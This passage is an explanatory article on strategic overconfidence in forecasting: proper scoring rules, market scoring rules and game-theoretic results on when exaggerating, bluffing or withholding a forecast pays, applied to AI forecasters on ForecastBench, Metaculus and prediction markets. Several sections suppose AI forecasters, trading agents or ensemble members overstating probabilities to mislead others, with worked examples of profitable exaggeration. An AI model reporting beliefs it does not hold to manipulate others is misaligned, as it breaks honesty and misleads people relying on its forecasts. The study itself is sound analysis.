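# Strategic overconfidence in AI forecasters whose reports influence other forecasters

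## What is strategic overconfidence, and where do AI forecasters read each other's forecasts?

Strategic overconfidence means reporting a probability more extreme than one's belief in order to gain from its effect on others. It can arise wherever forecasters report in turn and later ones can see earlier reports. Prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of future events, work this way, as do many public forecasting sites. The theory grew out of research on human traders. As of late 2026, AI systems enter the same tournaments and markets as people, and many see someone else's forecast before giving their own.

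Suppose Alice believes that a product has an 80% chance of launching on time, but announces 95%. Bob, who forecasts next, respects Alice's record and has weak evidence of his own that the launch will be on time, so he forecasts 97%. Alice still thinks the right figure is somewhere in the eighties. If the two are trading, she can bet against Bob's number at better odds than if she had announced 80%. She gave a forecast she thought was inaccurate in order to influence Bob's.

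Miscalibration, bluffing and withholding can look much like strategic overconfidence. Miscalibration is any mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, whatever its cause, and most of it is probably honest error. Bluffing means reporting contrary to one's evidence to mislead later forecasters, as when Alice has good news about the launch but announces 30%. A strategically overconfident forecaster instead moves in the direction the evidence supports, but too far. Withholding means revealing less than one knows, or staying silent, to use the information later. For example, Alice might announce 60% and keep the rest of her news for another round.

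Outcomes alone don't show whether overconfidence is honest or strategic. Suppose a forecaster gave each of a hundred launches a 95% chance, and eighty happened. An honest forecaster who trusted product managers too much would leave that record, and so would Alice. A forecaster whose private beliefs were too timid, at 80% for events that happen 95% of the time, could even exaggerate for gain and end up perfectly calibrated. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the forecaster believed when it reported. An experimenter can supply the evidence, and so know what an honest report would be, or check whether the same forecaster gives a different number when nobody will read it.

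### Scores that reward honesty

A forecaster that cares only about its score will report its true belief if the score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected score is highest when it does so. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large online forecasting platform, gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Under this rule, a forecaster that believes the chance of rolling a six is 17% would average 0.72 by reporting 17% and 0.80 by reporting 5%, so it would benefit from exaggerating even if nobody else read its forecast.

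The two standard proper rules are the logarithmic score and the Brier score. Write *p* for the reported probability that an event happens.

- The log score is ln *p* if the event happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Higher is better, and the best possible score is zero.
- The Brier score is (*p* − *x*)², where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is a penalty, so lower is better.

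Let *q* be the forecaster's true belief. The expected log score for reporting *p* is *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope in *p* is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is below *q*, zero at *p* = *q* and negative above it, so the honest report maximizes the expected score. The expected Brier penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*.

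A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely but reports 95% raises their expected Brier penalty from 0.16 to 0.1825. The log score is harsher near 0% and 100%. On Metaculus' rescaled version, the same forecaster can expect +28 points for reporting 80%, +21 for 90% and −34 for 99%.

Both derivations assume that the report affects only its own score. If other people read the report and the forecaster gains from their reaction, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that honest reporting is the forecaster's best strategy.

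### The market scoring rule, and what re-entry does to it

The economist Robin Hanson turned proper scoring rules into a kind of market, called a market scoring rule. Participants share one forecast that any of them may change, and whoever changes it earns the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. The logarithmic version (LMSR) uses the score *b* ln *p*, where *b* sets the size of the stakes (*b* = 1 from here on). Suppose the market opens at 50%, Alice moves it to 80%, and Bob then moves it to 90%.

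| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, 50% to 80% | ln(0.80/0.50) = +0.47 | ln(0.20/0.50) = −0.92 |
| Bob, 80% to 90% | ln(0.90/0.80) = +0.12 | ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.69 |
| Paid out by the operator | +0.59 | −1.61 |

The middle forecasts cancel, so the operator's total payment depends only on where the market opened and where it closed. For a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, the payment can never exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The operator is subsidizing the market to buy information. Without a subsidy, theory predicts that rational, risk-neutral traders who start from the same prior will not trade at all, because each would treat an offer to trade as a warning, as *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) notes.

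A trader who moves the LMSR from *r* to its own belief *q* expects to earn *q* ln(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)). This is the relative entropy between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how far apart they are. It is zero when the trader agrees with the market and positive otherwise. Alice's belief is 80% and the opening price is 50%, so she expects to earn 0.19.

A myopic forecaster, one that considers only the score of its current report and ignores later rounds, does best here by reporting honestly. Alice can't change the old forecast's score, which she has to subtract, so her own report affects her profit only through an ordinary proper scoring rule. If she moves the market to 95% instead of her honest 80%, her expected profit drops from 0.19 to 0.05.

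This argument no longer holds when there is re-entry, the chance to report again after others have responded. Suppose Alice pushes the price to 95%, Bob leaves it there, and Alice then moves it down to 80%. Her second trade earns ln(0.80/0.95) if the event happens and ln(0.20/0.05) if it does not. In either case, her two trades together earn exactly what a single honest move from 50% to 80% would have, so she loses nothing by exaggerating. If Bob reacts by moving the price still further from the truth, she has more to correct and earns more for correcting it. But Bob may see through the 95% and bring the price down himself, in which case he gains the 0.14 that Alice gave up and she cannot recover it.

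Alice's best report now depends on what Bob will do, which depends on what he thinks she is doing. Chen and colleagues call it "truthful betting" when a trader immediately moves the price to match their belief. They describe a long-standing worry about these markets, that a trader might sacrifice some early profit to mislead others and then exploit their mistakes. Whether this can work when Bob understands the game depends on how Alice's private evidence relates to his.

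### Where AI forecasters see other forecasts

AI forecasts have only recently become good enough to deserve this kind of attention. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with the caveat that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Metaculus runs a separate tournament series called FutureEval, in which its professional forecasters ("Pros") beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. For the summer 2026 season Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, put the Pros'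 lead at 0.26 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), although four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot. In August de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasting agents, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such agents held five of the top ten places in the running standings of the Metaculus Cup, including first. In November Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude trail the specialised systems by about six months. An exaggerated report from such a system would influence other forecasters because they would lose good information if they ignored reports of that quality.

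How much of the crowd's opinion a forecaster sees before reporting varies a good deal from place to place.

| Setting | Visible before reporting | Chance to report again |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions (tournament board) | A market price, ten days old on the due date | No |
| FutureEval, bots | No crowd or Pro forecasts | Little: questions close after 1.5 hours, and only the forecast at closing counts |
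| FutureEval, Pros | The other Pros' forecasts and comments | Yes, over three days |
| Metaculus main site | Nothing at first, then the crowd's forecast | Yes, until the question closes |
| Kalshi and Polymarket | The current price | Yes, at any time |

ForecastBench has the best-documented case of AI systems reading an earlier report. Half of its questions come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and AI forecasters see the source's own price for each of these in their prompts. The superforecasters saw it too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines what the forecasters added to that price. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions to test scored significantly worse than the market, and none scored significantly better. Without the correction, only Cassi's system and the superforecaster median scored significantly better.

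Dominus says those counts are based on the price the forecasters were given, but the benchmark's scoring code uses the price on the day the forecasts were due. That price is ten days newer and noticeably more accurate (a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843), so some of the 442 may have lost to information they never had. The fairer comparison is with what Dominus calls the copier line, the score for submitting the old price unchanged. In August 2026 it was 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and a constant answer of 50% earns 50. Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored at or below that line. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points above it and Cassi 5.67.

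The Forecasting Research Institute also runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the market price. By Dominus's calculation, they score 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Nearly all of their skill on these questions came from the price, which is someone else's earlier report, and copying it outright would have scored higher still. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* had already pointed out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with market prices, and complained that nobody had examined whether the top systems forecast independently. Good Judgment sells human superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the complaint is reasonable. A high correlation does not prove copying, though, because a system may have looked up a live price or reached the same number by its own route.

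ForecastBench has only half of what Alice needs to benefit from exaggerating. Its AI systems read an earlier report, but they forecast each market question only once and their forecasts don't affect the market the question came from, so a system that exaggerated would just score worse.

Metaculus has tried to keep bots from seeing other forecasters' predictions. When it launched the bot series in 2024, it announced that open questions would display no crowd forecast and that only a bot's forecast at closing would count. In the spring 2026 season, it kept the Pros' forecasts private so that bots could not copy them, and hid the bots' forecasts as well. But according to its summer announcement, some FutureEval questions also appear on the main site, so a bot that searches the web might still find a crowd forecast there.

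On its main site, Metaculus temporarily hides the crowd's forecast when a question opens because the first predictions might bias later ones. According to the Metaculus scoring guide, people could also get decent scores by copying the crowd. After that the forecast is public and anyone can revise their own until the question closes, which is full re-entry. Bots may enter the Metaculus Cup alongside people, but can't win prizes. Another Metaculus competition, Market Pulse, pays bots and requires them to keep updating their forecasts.

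Still, exaggeration has less influence on Metaculus than in a market. The crowd's forecast is a median weighted towards recent reports, so in a large crowd at 70%, a report of 95% shifts it hardly more than a report of 80% would. Metaculus also leaves bots out of its aggregates by default. And because scores average over the whole time a forecast stands, an inflated forecast keeps lowering its author's expected score until the author corrects it. The Peer score is more vulnerable because it is a forecaster's log score minus the average of everyone else's, so a forecaster who could mislead the others would gain from their errors. Metaculus' assurance that forecasters score best by predicting what they believe holds if the others' forecasts stay fixed.

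AI agents that trade in prediction markets have the same opportunity Alice had, because they move a price that everyone reads, including other agents, and can trade again a minute later. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) met one founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another who reported large margins on both Kalshi and its rival Polymarket. These are founders' stories told at a conference, and nothing in them suggests manipulation. The previous section's arithmetic doesn't apply directly to Kalshi and Polymarket, because they match buyers with sellers instead of using a market scoring rule. But Chen and colleagues point out that ordinary two-sided markets don't give informed traders a reason to reveal everything at once either.

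The last kind of chain runs inside a single product. In Cassi's system, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, an ensemble of models produces forecasts, and another language model reads their reasoning and sets the final number. An overconfident member of the ensemble could sway that last model just as Alice sways Bob. As far as the published description shows, the members have no incentive to do this, because they have no separate accounts and the product gets one score. A developer would create that incentive by rewarding each member in training for how far the final answer moved toward its forecast.

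## When does overstating a forecast pay under a market scoring rule?

Overstating pays when Alice earns more from Bob's mistake than she loses by reporting a number she doesn't believe. Whether she can depends on the scoring rule, how her evidence relates to his, and how much he trusts her. In the simplest case, where their errors are unrelated and Bob takes her report at face value, exaggerating always loses money under the LMSR but can pay under the Brier score.

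### The Alice-Bob-Alice game

The smallest model with re-entry has three moves. Alice changes the market's forecast, Bob changes it, and Alice changes it again before the outcome is known. Each starts with one piece of private evidence, called a signal, and no further news arrives. Both know how often each signal occurs under each outcome, and each wants the highest expected total reward.

Bob reports only once, so he is honest, and Alice is honest on her last turn. Only her first report might be dishonest, and it too would be honest if she had no second turn. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) gives three conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for honesty in its model of these markets: each forecaster reports once and influences others only through that report, the order of reporting is fixed, and each forecaster believes that listening to others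 won't lower their own expected reward.

Chen and colleagues extend their results from a model with two players and three moves to markets with any finite number of traders and rounds. They take any trader who reports twice, Alice, and treat everyone who trades between her two turns as a single trader, Bob, who holds all of their evidence. If Alice would be honest against every such Bob, she will also be honest in the larger market.

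The usual test of honesty is whether it forms an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Honesty fails this test if Alice can gain by misreporting when Bob believes her.

### Why Alice wants Bob to earn as little as possible

*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) proves that Alice maximises her expected total reward by choosing the first report that minimises Bob's expected reward. The proof adds up the three rewards, where *S*(*f*) is the score that a forecast *f* receives once the outcome is known.

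| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| Alice's first report | *S*(first report) − *S*(opening forecast) |
| Bob's report | *S*(Bob's report) − *S*(first report) |
| Alice's final report | *S*(final report) − *S*(Bob's report) |
| Sum | *S*(final report) − *S*(opening forecast) |

Alice can't change the opening forecast, and her first report doesn't change the final one. She knows what she told Bob and how he would have combined it with each signal he might have, so she can work out his signal from his report. Her final report is then the honest forecast based on both signals, whatever she said at the start. The two players are therefore dividing a fixed total score, and anything Bob doesn't get goes to Alice. This holds for every outcome and every signal Bob might have, so it also holds for the averages Alice expects when she makes her first report.

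Bob earns money by improving on the forecast he finds. An exaggerated report from Alice helps him by giving him an error to correct, but it also hurts him by misleading him about what the correct forecast is. Alice gains from exaggerating when the harm to Bob is larger than the benefit to him.

The argument is weaker if Bob would give the same report whatever his signal was, because Alice then can't recover the signal and the two of them have less total score to divide. This limits how far she can exaggerate.

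### An exaggeration that pays

In the product launch example, the market opens at 50%, and Alice's evidence puts the chance of an on-time launch at 80%. Bob is about to hear either good or bad news. He gets good news in 80% of the cases where the launch will be on time and in 20% of the cases where it will be late. These rates are the same whatever Alice has heard, so their signals are conditionally independent given the outcome.

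Evidence of this kind is easiest to combine as odds. Bob's good news multiplies the odds of an on-time launch by four, and his bad news divides them by four. If Alice honestly reports 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, Bob moves to 16 to 1 (94.1%) after good news and to even odds (50%) after bad news. Chen and colleagues show that when the signals are conditionally independent, Bob needs only Alice's stated probability to do this and doesn't need to know what she heard.

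Bob has only Alice's report to go on. He doesn't know how strong her evidence is, so 95% is as believable to him as 80%. If she reports 95%, or 19 to 1, he moves to 76 to 1 (98.7%) after good news and to 4.75 to 1 (82.6%) after bad news.

Now suppose the market pays each trader the amount by which they reduce the Brier penalty. The opening forecast has a penalty of 0.25. An honest report lowers the expected penalty to 0.16, so Alice expects to earn 0.09, and she has nothing left to correct after Bob's turn. If she reports 95%, she lowers the expected penalty only to 0.1825 and expects to earn 0.0675, which is 0.0225 less.

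She more than recovers that on her second turn. If Bob had good news, she moves the price from 98.7% down to 94.1% and expects to earn the square of the gap, 0.0021. If he had bad news, she moves it from 82.6% down to 50% and expects to earn 0.1063. At the start, she gives good news a probability of 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and bad news a probability of 0.32. Her expected gain from the second turn is therefore 0.68 × 0.0021 + 0.32 × 0.1063, or about 0.0355. Her total rises from 0.090 to about 0.103.

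Nearly all of the profit comes from the case where Bob gets bad news. His news should have brought the price down to 50%, but he trusted Alice's inflated figure and stopped at 83%. Her figure made her evidence look much stronger than it was, which matters most when his own evidence points the other way.

The table gives her expected rewards for other first reports, together with her total if the market used the LMSR.

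| Alice's first report | Brier, first turn | Brier, second turn | Brier, total | LMSR, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.0500 | 0.0213 | 0.0713 | 0.163 |
| 80% (honest) | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.193 |
| 90% | 0.0800 | 0.0125 | 0.0925 | 0.184 |
| 95% | 0.0675 | 0.0355 | 0.1030 | 0.172 |
| 99% | 0.0539 | 0.0702 | 0.1241 | 0.157 |
| 100% | 0.0500 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 | undefined |

Alice loses by understating her forecast here. If she says 60%, she loses 0.04 on her first turn and gains back only 0.021. Bob ends up at 86% or 27% when he should be at 94% or 50%, but these errors are too small to make up her loss. An outright bluff in the other direction would benefit her only if she reported a chance below about 1.3% and Bob believed it.

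Small exaggerations also leave her worse off. At 82% her total is just below 0.09, and she doesn't break even until about 84%. Ban calls such a setting "locally truthful", meaning that small departures from the truth cost money but a big enough lie may pay. A researcher or trader who tried only small distortions could wrongly conclude that lying never pays.

The last row is the exception mentioned earlier. If Alice claims to be certain and Bob believes her, no evidence can change his mind, so he leaves the price at 100% and Alice learns nothing about his news. On her second turn she can only return to her original 80%, which earns back exactly the 0.04 she gave up. At 99%, Bob still moves the price a little, to 99.7% or 96.1%, so she can tell which news he had. Her best lie is therefore the one closest to certainty that still lets her read Bob's response. In practice, that would depend on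 Bob calculating precisely and on nobody else moving the price between her turns.

### Why the same exaggeration loses under the LMSR

Under the LMSR, Alice loses 0.140 on her first turn by reporting 95% instead of 80% and gains 0.119 on her second, for a net loss of 0.021. Bob makes the same mistakes as before, but the log score penalizes Alice's overstatement more heavily because it is harsher near certainty.

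Alice couldn't do better by picking some other number, and the proof shows why. Let *p* be her true belief and *r* her first report. Write *f*₁(*s*) for the probability that Bob receives signal *s* if the event happens, and *f*₀(*s*) for the probability if it doesn't. A forecast of *r* then implies that Bob will receive signal *s* with probability

*Z*(*r*,*s*) = *r* *f*₁(*s*) + (1 − *r*) *f*₀(*s*).

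In the example, a forecast of 80% implies a 68% chance that Bob has good news, and a forecast of 95% implies a 77% chance.

Bob believes Alice, so by Bayes' rule he reports *r* *f*₁(*s*)/*Z*(*r*,*s*). His reward is the log score of his own report minus the log score of hers.

- If the event happens, he gets ln[*r* *f*₁(*s*)/*Z*(*r*,*s*)] − ln *r*, which simplifies to ln *f*₁(*s*) − ln *Z*(*r*,*s*).
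- If it doesn't, he gets ln[(1 − *r*) *f*₀(*s*)/*Z*(*r*,*s*)] − ln(1 − *r*), which simplifies to ln *f*₀(*s*) − ln *Z*(*r*,*s*).

Alice's report has cancelled out of everything except the last term, and that term is the same for both outcomes. By Ban's theorem she wants Bob's expected reward to be as low as possible. She expects signal *s* with probability *Z*(*p*,*s*), so she should choose *r* to maximise

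Σ *Z*(*p*,*s*) ln *Z*(*r*,*s*), summed over Bob's possible signals.

This is the expected log score of someone who forecasts Bob's signal, believes the probabilities are *Z*(*p*,*s*), and announces *Z*(*r*,*s*). The log score is proper, so its expected value is highest when the announced probabilities match the believed ones. If Bob's signal carries any information about the event, they match only when *r* = *p*, so Alice should report honestly.

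So her forecast of the launch is also a forecast of Bob's news, and over her two turns the LMSR penalises her for any inaccuracy in her forecast of his news. By misreporting, she loses the relative entropy between the two sets of probabilities. For a report of 95%, this is 0.68 ln(0.68/0.77) + 0.32 ln(0.32/0.23) = 0.021, the difference between 0.193 and 0.172 in the table.

Chen, Reeves and colleagues gave the first version of this result in *Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets*, by a slightly different route. They likened Alice's decision to choosing whether to trade before or after Bob. Misreporting and then correcting the price amounts to letting Bob go first, and Alice prefers to go first when their signals are conditionally independent. The advantage of going first is again a relative entropy between two forecasts of Bob's signal, so it can't be negative.

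The later paper by Chen and colleagues strengthened the result by dropping the assumption that Bob trusts Alice. Suppose he knows her strategy, whatever it is, and interprets her reports accordingly. His expected profit then equals the uncertainty about his signal that remains after Alice's report, minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the outcome. Alice can affect only the first part. Her report can't reveal more about Bob's signal than her own signal does, and an honest report reveals just as much, so honesty gives Bob less profit than any other strategy would. They conclude that honesty is the only equilibrium, provided that every signal changes its holder's belief and no two signals lead to the same belief.

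This is a strong result, but it relies on both conditional independence and the logarithmic scoring rule. Conditional independence means that *f*₁ and *f*₀ don't depend on what Alice has heard. The logarithm turns Bob's ratio into a difference, so *r* cancels. Conditional independence can fail when signals are correlated or complementary, and a different scoring rule wouldn't have the logarithm that makes *r* cancel.

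*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) concludes that the protection conditional independence gives is "apparently quite special to the log scoring rule". Its counterexample for the quadratic (Brier) rule has an event that is initially 90% likely and two forecasters, Alice and Bob, whose signals are each right 80% of the time. One piece of bad news lowers the forecast from 90% to 69%, and a second has a larger effect, lowering it to 36%. If both report honestly, Alice, who goes first, expects to earn about 0.015 and Bob about 0.019. Alice would therefore rather leave the price alone, wait for Bob to report and then use her evidence. The Brier rule gives her an incentive here to withhold information, rather than to exaggerate as in the launch example.

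Ban finds that honesty fails more widely when forecasters predict a quantity, such as a company's earnings, from signals with normally distributed errors. Under the quadratic rule, honesty is never Alice's best response to an honest and trusting Bob, however closely their signals are correlated. The proof uses very large lies. The quadratic penalty levels off, so once Alice's report is far enough from the truth, moving it further barely lowers her score. The lie also moves Bob's forecast away from the truth, and he loses more than she does because his forecast is based on more evidence and so is more tightly concentrated. The log penalty keeps growing with the size of the error, and when the signals are conditionally independent, it grows fast enough to make honesty Alice's best response.

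### How strong could her evidence be?

In the launch example, Bob believed 95% because, for all he knew, Alice had evidence that good. If he knows more about her, she has less room to exaggerate.

In the equilibrium that Chen and colleagues construct, Bob knows every belief that Alice's evidence could support. If she reports something more extreme than any of them, he treats it as the most extreme belief on the list. Suppose her evidence can leave her only at 80% or 20%. When she reports 95%, he reads it as 80% and moves to 94% or 50%, just as he would have if she had reported honestly. Under the Brier rule, her exaggeration lowers her expected score by 0.0225 and raises Bob's by the same amount.

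She could pretend to have the opposite evidence and report 20%, but she would expect to lose 0.075 overall, whereas honesty would earn her 0.09. An intermediate report doesn't help either if Bob reads it as a mixture of the two possibilities, as in the 60% row. With these numbers, honesty is an equilibrium even under the Brier rule. Exaggeration was profitable earlier because Bob knew which way her evidence pointed but not how strong it was.

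Bluffing costs more than exaggerating the strength of the evidence, because the bluffer's first trade is in the wrong direction. Exaggeration is also harder for Bob to check.

### When Bob expects exaggeration

If Bob understood this incentive to overstate, he would not take 95% at face value. Ghoneim and Williamson think it is unreasonable to assume that someone who can behave strategically will believe everyone else is truthful, and Ban points out that a player who knows about another's distortion should correct for it.

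A predictable distortion is easy to correct. If Bob knows that Alice says 95% whenever she believes 80%, he can move the price back to 80% and collect the expected profit she gave up, even before he uses his own information. Chen and colleagues prove a general lemma for the LMSR that if Alice's strategy minimizes Bob's expected profit, each of her reports must equal the probability of the event given that she made that report. Otherwise, Bob could profit by correcting the systematic bias.

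Under the Brier rule, Bob's scepticism doesn't restore honesty. If he expected honest reports, he would believe them, and Alice would then want to exaggerate again. In equilibrium she can be vague, although she can't fool him on average.

In *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion*, Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2020) find that, instead, Alice in effect sorts her possible signals into groups, perhaps with some randomness, and reports the true average probability for the group. She chooses the grouping that leaves Bob the smallest expected gain. Anunrojwong and colleagues first solve an easier game in which Alice must announce her grouping in advance and stick to it. They then show that, up to an arbitrarily small error, the best grouping in that game is also an equilibrium of the ordinary market, where she makes no commitment. If Bob expected some other grouping, Alice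 could switch to the best one. Bob would earn no more than before even if he knew about the switch, and less still if he didn't know and misread her reports. The argument requires Bob's report to reveal his signal, as Ban's did. When it doesn't, slightly changing Alice's strategy usually fixes the problem.

A variation on the launch example shows how equilibrium reporting differs from simple exaggeration. The market opens at 50%, and Bob's news is still right 80% of the time, but both players now know that Alice's evidence is equally likely to leave her at 5%, 20%, 80% or 95%. If Bob trusted her under the Brier rule, Alice would claim 95% when she believed 80%, as before. In equilibrium, she instead reports 87.5% for both favourable signals and 12.5% for both unfavourable ones. The table shows how this affects Bob's expected reward when her evidence is favourable.

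| | Separate honest reports of 80% and 95% | A single report of 87.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's expected reward, Brier | 0.0235 | 0.0216 |
| Bob's expected reward, LMSR | 0.0827 | 0.0878 |

Under the Brier rule, Bob loses about 0.002 from the vagueness and Alice gains the same amount. Under the LMSR, the same vagueness would help Bob, so Alice reports honestly, as the uniqueness result requires.

Bob isn't systematically deceived in this equilibrium, because he knows that when Alice says 87.5%, the launch is on time 87.5% of the time. But half of those reports overstate her belief and the other half understate it, so he can't tell strong evidence from moderate evidence, and his own forecast is less accurate than it could have been. After Bob's turn, the expected Brier penalty is 0.088, compared with 0.080 if Alice had been honest. The price doesn't reflect all her information until she reveals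 the rest on her second turn. Anyone who relies on the price before then has a worse forecast, and if the market closes before that turn, the information she withheld is never revealed.

With other kinds of evidence, a sceptical Bob has to discount Alice's reports even under the LMSR. Both papers by Chen, Reeves and others include a game in which Alice and Bob each see one coin and the market forecasts whether both are heads. If Bob trusted her, Alice could see tails, act as if she had seen heads, and wait for Bob to push the price to 100% if he had heads. She would know that the event was impossible and could collect an unlimited reward. The analysis allows Alice only two options, betting honestly or acting as if she had heads. With fair coins, in equilibrium she bets honestly two-thirds of the time and acts as if she had heads the rest of the time, whatever her coin shows. When Bob has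 heads and Alice appears to have heads too, he moves the price to 75%. Even if Alice really does have heads, she can't persuade him to go higher, so the price stays too low until her second turn, although their two coins together make the event certain.

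## Which kinds of private information make honesty the best policy?

When Alice's and Bob's signals are conditionally independent, the logarithmic market scoring rule gives Alice no reason to mislead Bob. Chen and Waggoner generalize that condition to any proper scoring rule and any kind of evidence. Alice should report early if knowing her evidence makes Bob's less valuable, and wait if it makes his more valuable, because this leaves Bob as little to earn as possible.

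### Substitutes and complements

A piece of evidence is worth the amount by which it raises a forecaster's expected score. Chen and Waggoner give the example of a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes, because each is less useful once the commuter has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither predicts rain well alone, but rain is likely when the two are close together.

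In the launch example, Alice and Bob have separate readings of the same fact, and these are substitutes. For an example of complements, suppose two suppliers have each used one of two types of connector, and the product will launch on time only if the connectors match. Alice knows which type the first supplier used, and Bob knows which type the second used. If each supplier was equally likely to use either type, Alice and Bob each still put the chance of a match at 50%, but together they know whether the connectors match.

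The table gives the value of each kind of evidence under the LMSR, for a market that opens at the correct prior.

| Evidence | One person's evidence alone | Extra value of the other's |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings, each right 80% of the time | 0.193 | 0.127 |
| Two connectors, both types equally likely | 0 | 0.693 |
| Two connectors, one type used 60% of the time | 0.019 | 0.673 |

In the last row, the market opens at 52% and Alice's honest forecast is 60% or 40%, depending on her connector. If she reports it, she earns 0.019. Bob then knows both connectors, moves the price to 0% or 100% and earns 0.673. If she leaves the price alone, Bob moves it to 60% or 40%. She infers his connector from that move and earns the 0.673 instead.

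Two readings of the same fact aren't always substitutes. Ban describes an expert who predicts a quantity, such as a company's earnings per share. Every reading is off by the same unknown amount and is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the true figure is $2.00 and the error is 10 cents, each reading is either $2.10 or $1.90. One reading doesn't reveal the true figure, but averaging a high reading and a low one gives it exactly. The expert receives a reading on Sunday, the public receives one on Monday, the expert receives another on Tuesday, and the company announces the figure on Wednesday.

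If the expert publishes Sunday's reading, there is a 50% chance that Monday's will differ from it and the whole market will know the answer. The expert can be the first to announce the exact figure only if Monday's reading matches Sunday's and Tuesday's differs, and the chance of that is 25%. An expert who keeps quiet can compare three readings on Tuesday, and there is a 75% chance that they aren't all the same. An expert who hides Sunday's reading therefore scores better on average under any scoring rule that rewards exact forecasts enough, including the logarithmic rule.

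### When everyone rushes and when everyone waits

Alice can do more than tell Bob everything or nothing. She can be vague, or choose her report partly at random. Chen and Waggoner therefore use a demanding definition. Write *V*(*X*) for the expected score of someone who knows *X* and forecasts honestly. Let *A* be Alice's evidence, *B* Bob's, and *A*′ any blurred version of *A*. Their evidence is a pair of strong substitutes if, for every *A*′,

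*V*(*A*′ and *B*) − *V*(*A*′) ≥ *V*(*A* and *B*) − *V*(*A*),

and if the same holds with their roles exchanged. The left side is Bob's expected reward when Alice reveals only *A*′ and he understands how she chose her report. The right side is his expected reward when she reveals everything. Strong complements reverse the inequality. Both definitions have a strict version, in which holding something back always makes a difference.

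Chen and Waggoner prove two main theorems about markets with any number of traders and any fixed order of trading.

- If the evidence consists of strict, strong substitutes, traders rush in every equilibrium. Each trader reports honestly before the next newcomer's first turn.
- If it consists of strict, strong complements, traders delay as long as possible in every equilibrium. Each trader reveals nothing until the trader whose last turn comes just before theirs has finished. This theorem uses a slightly stricter notion of equilibrium, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out.

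The converses also hold. If the evidence is not strong substitutes, there is some order of trading in which rushing is not an equilibrium, and if it is not strong complements, there is some order in which delaying is not one. The proof for substitutes uses the Alice-Bob-Alice game, in which Alice would rather reveal some *A*′ than *A* if *A*′ leaves Bob with less.

All four results assume that different evidence leads to different forecasts. The connectors with equally likely types violate this assumption. Alice and Bob each report 50% whatever they know, so neither learns anything from the other. With the 60% connectors, each can infer the other's evidence from the report.

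Chen and Waggoner show that those connectors are complements under every proper scoring rule, so no such rule makes honesty better for Alice than silence. There is no similar guarantee for honesty, because evidence is a substitute under every rule only in the trivial case where each person's share alone supports the same forecast as all the shares together.

### The same condition in terms of information

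Under the log rule, mutual information gives another way to state the condition. *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the average reduction in uncertainty about *Y* from learning *X*. If Alice stays silent, Bob expects to earn *I*(*B*;*E*), where *E* is the event. If she reports honestly, he expects to earn *I*(*B*;*E*|*A*), the information that his evidence adds to hers. Strong substitutes require that *I*(*B*;*E*|*A*′) is never smaller than *I*(*B*;*E*|*A*). For the simplest comparison, between silence and honesty, the chain rule for mutual information gives

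*I*(*B*;*E*) − *I*(*B*;*E*|*A*) = *I*(*A*;*B*) − *I*(*A*;*B*|*E*).

The left side is what Bob loses if Alice is honest. The right side is how well each one's evidence predicts the other's before the outcome is known, minus how well it does so afterwards. The two launch readings are independent once the outcome is known, so the last term is zero and Bob loses 0.066, the difference between 0.193 and 0.127. With equally likely connectors, Alice can infer nothing about Bob's type from her own until she learns whether the launch was on time, and then she can infer it exactly. The right side is −0.693, so Bob would win the whole prize if Alice were honest.

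Conditional independence favours honesty because it makes the formula's last term zero. Unconditional independence, where Alice can't learn anything about Bob's evidence from hers alone, favours silence because it makes *I*(*A*;*B*) zero. Chen and colleagues prove that informative signals about a yes-or-no event can't be independent in both ways.

Their examples suggest that private information tends to be conditionally independent when it is evidence about a settled fact, and unconditionally independent when it is part of what determines the outcome. Suppose a factory made a batch of products from good or bad materials, and 1% of products break in the first month if the materials were good and 10% if they were bad. The quality of the materials is already settled, so it is natural to assume that customers' experiences are independent given that quality. In an election, each voter's private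 information is their own vote, and the votes together decide the result. If people vote independently, their evidence is unconditionally independent.

### What traders do when their evidence is independent

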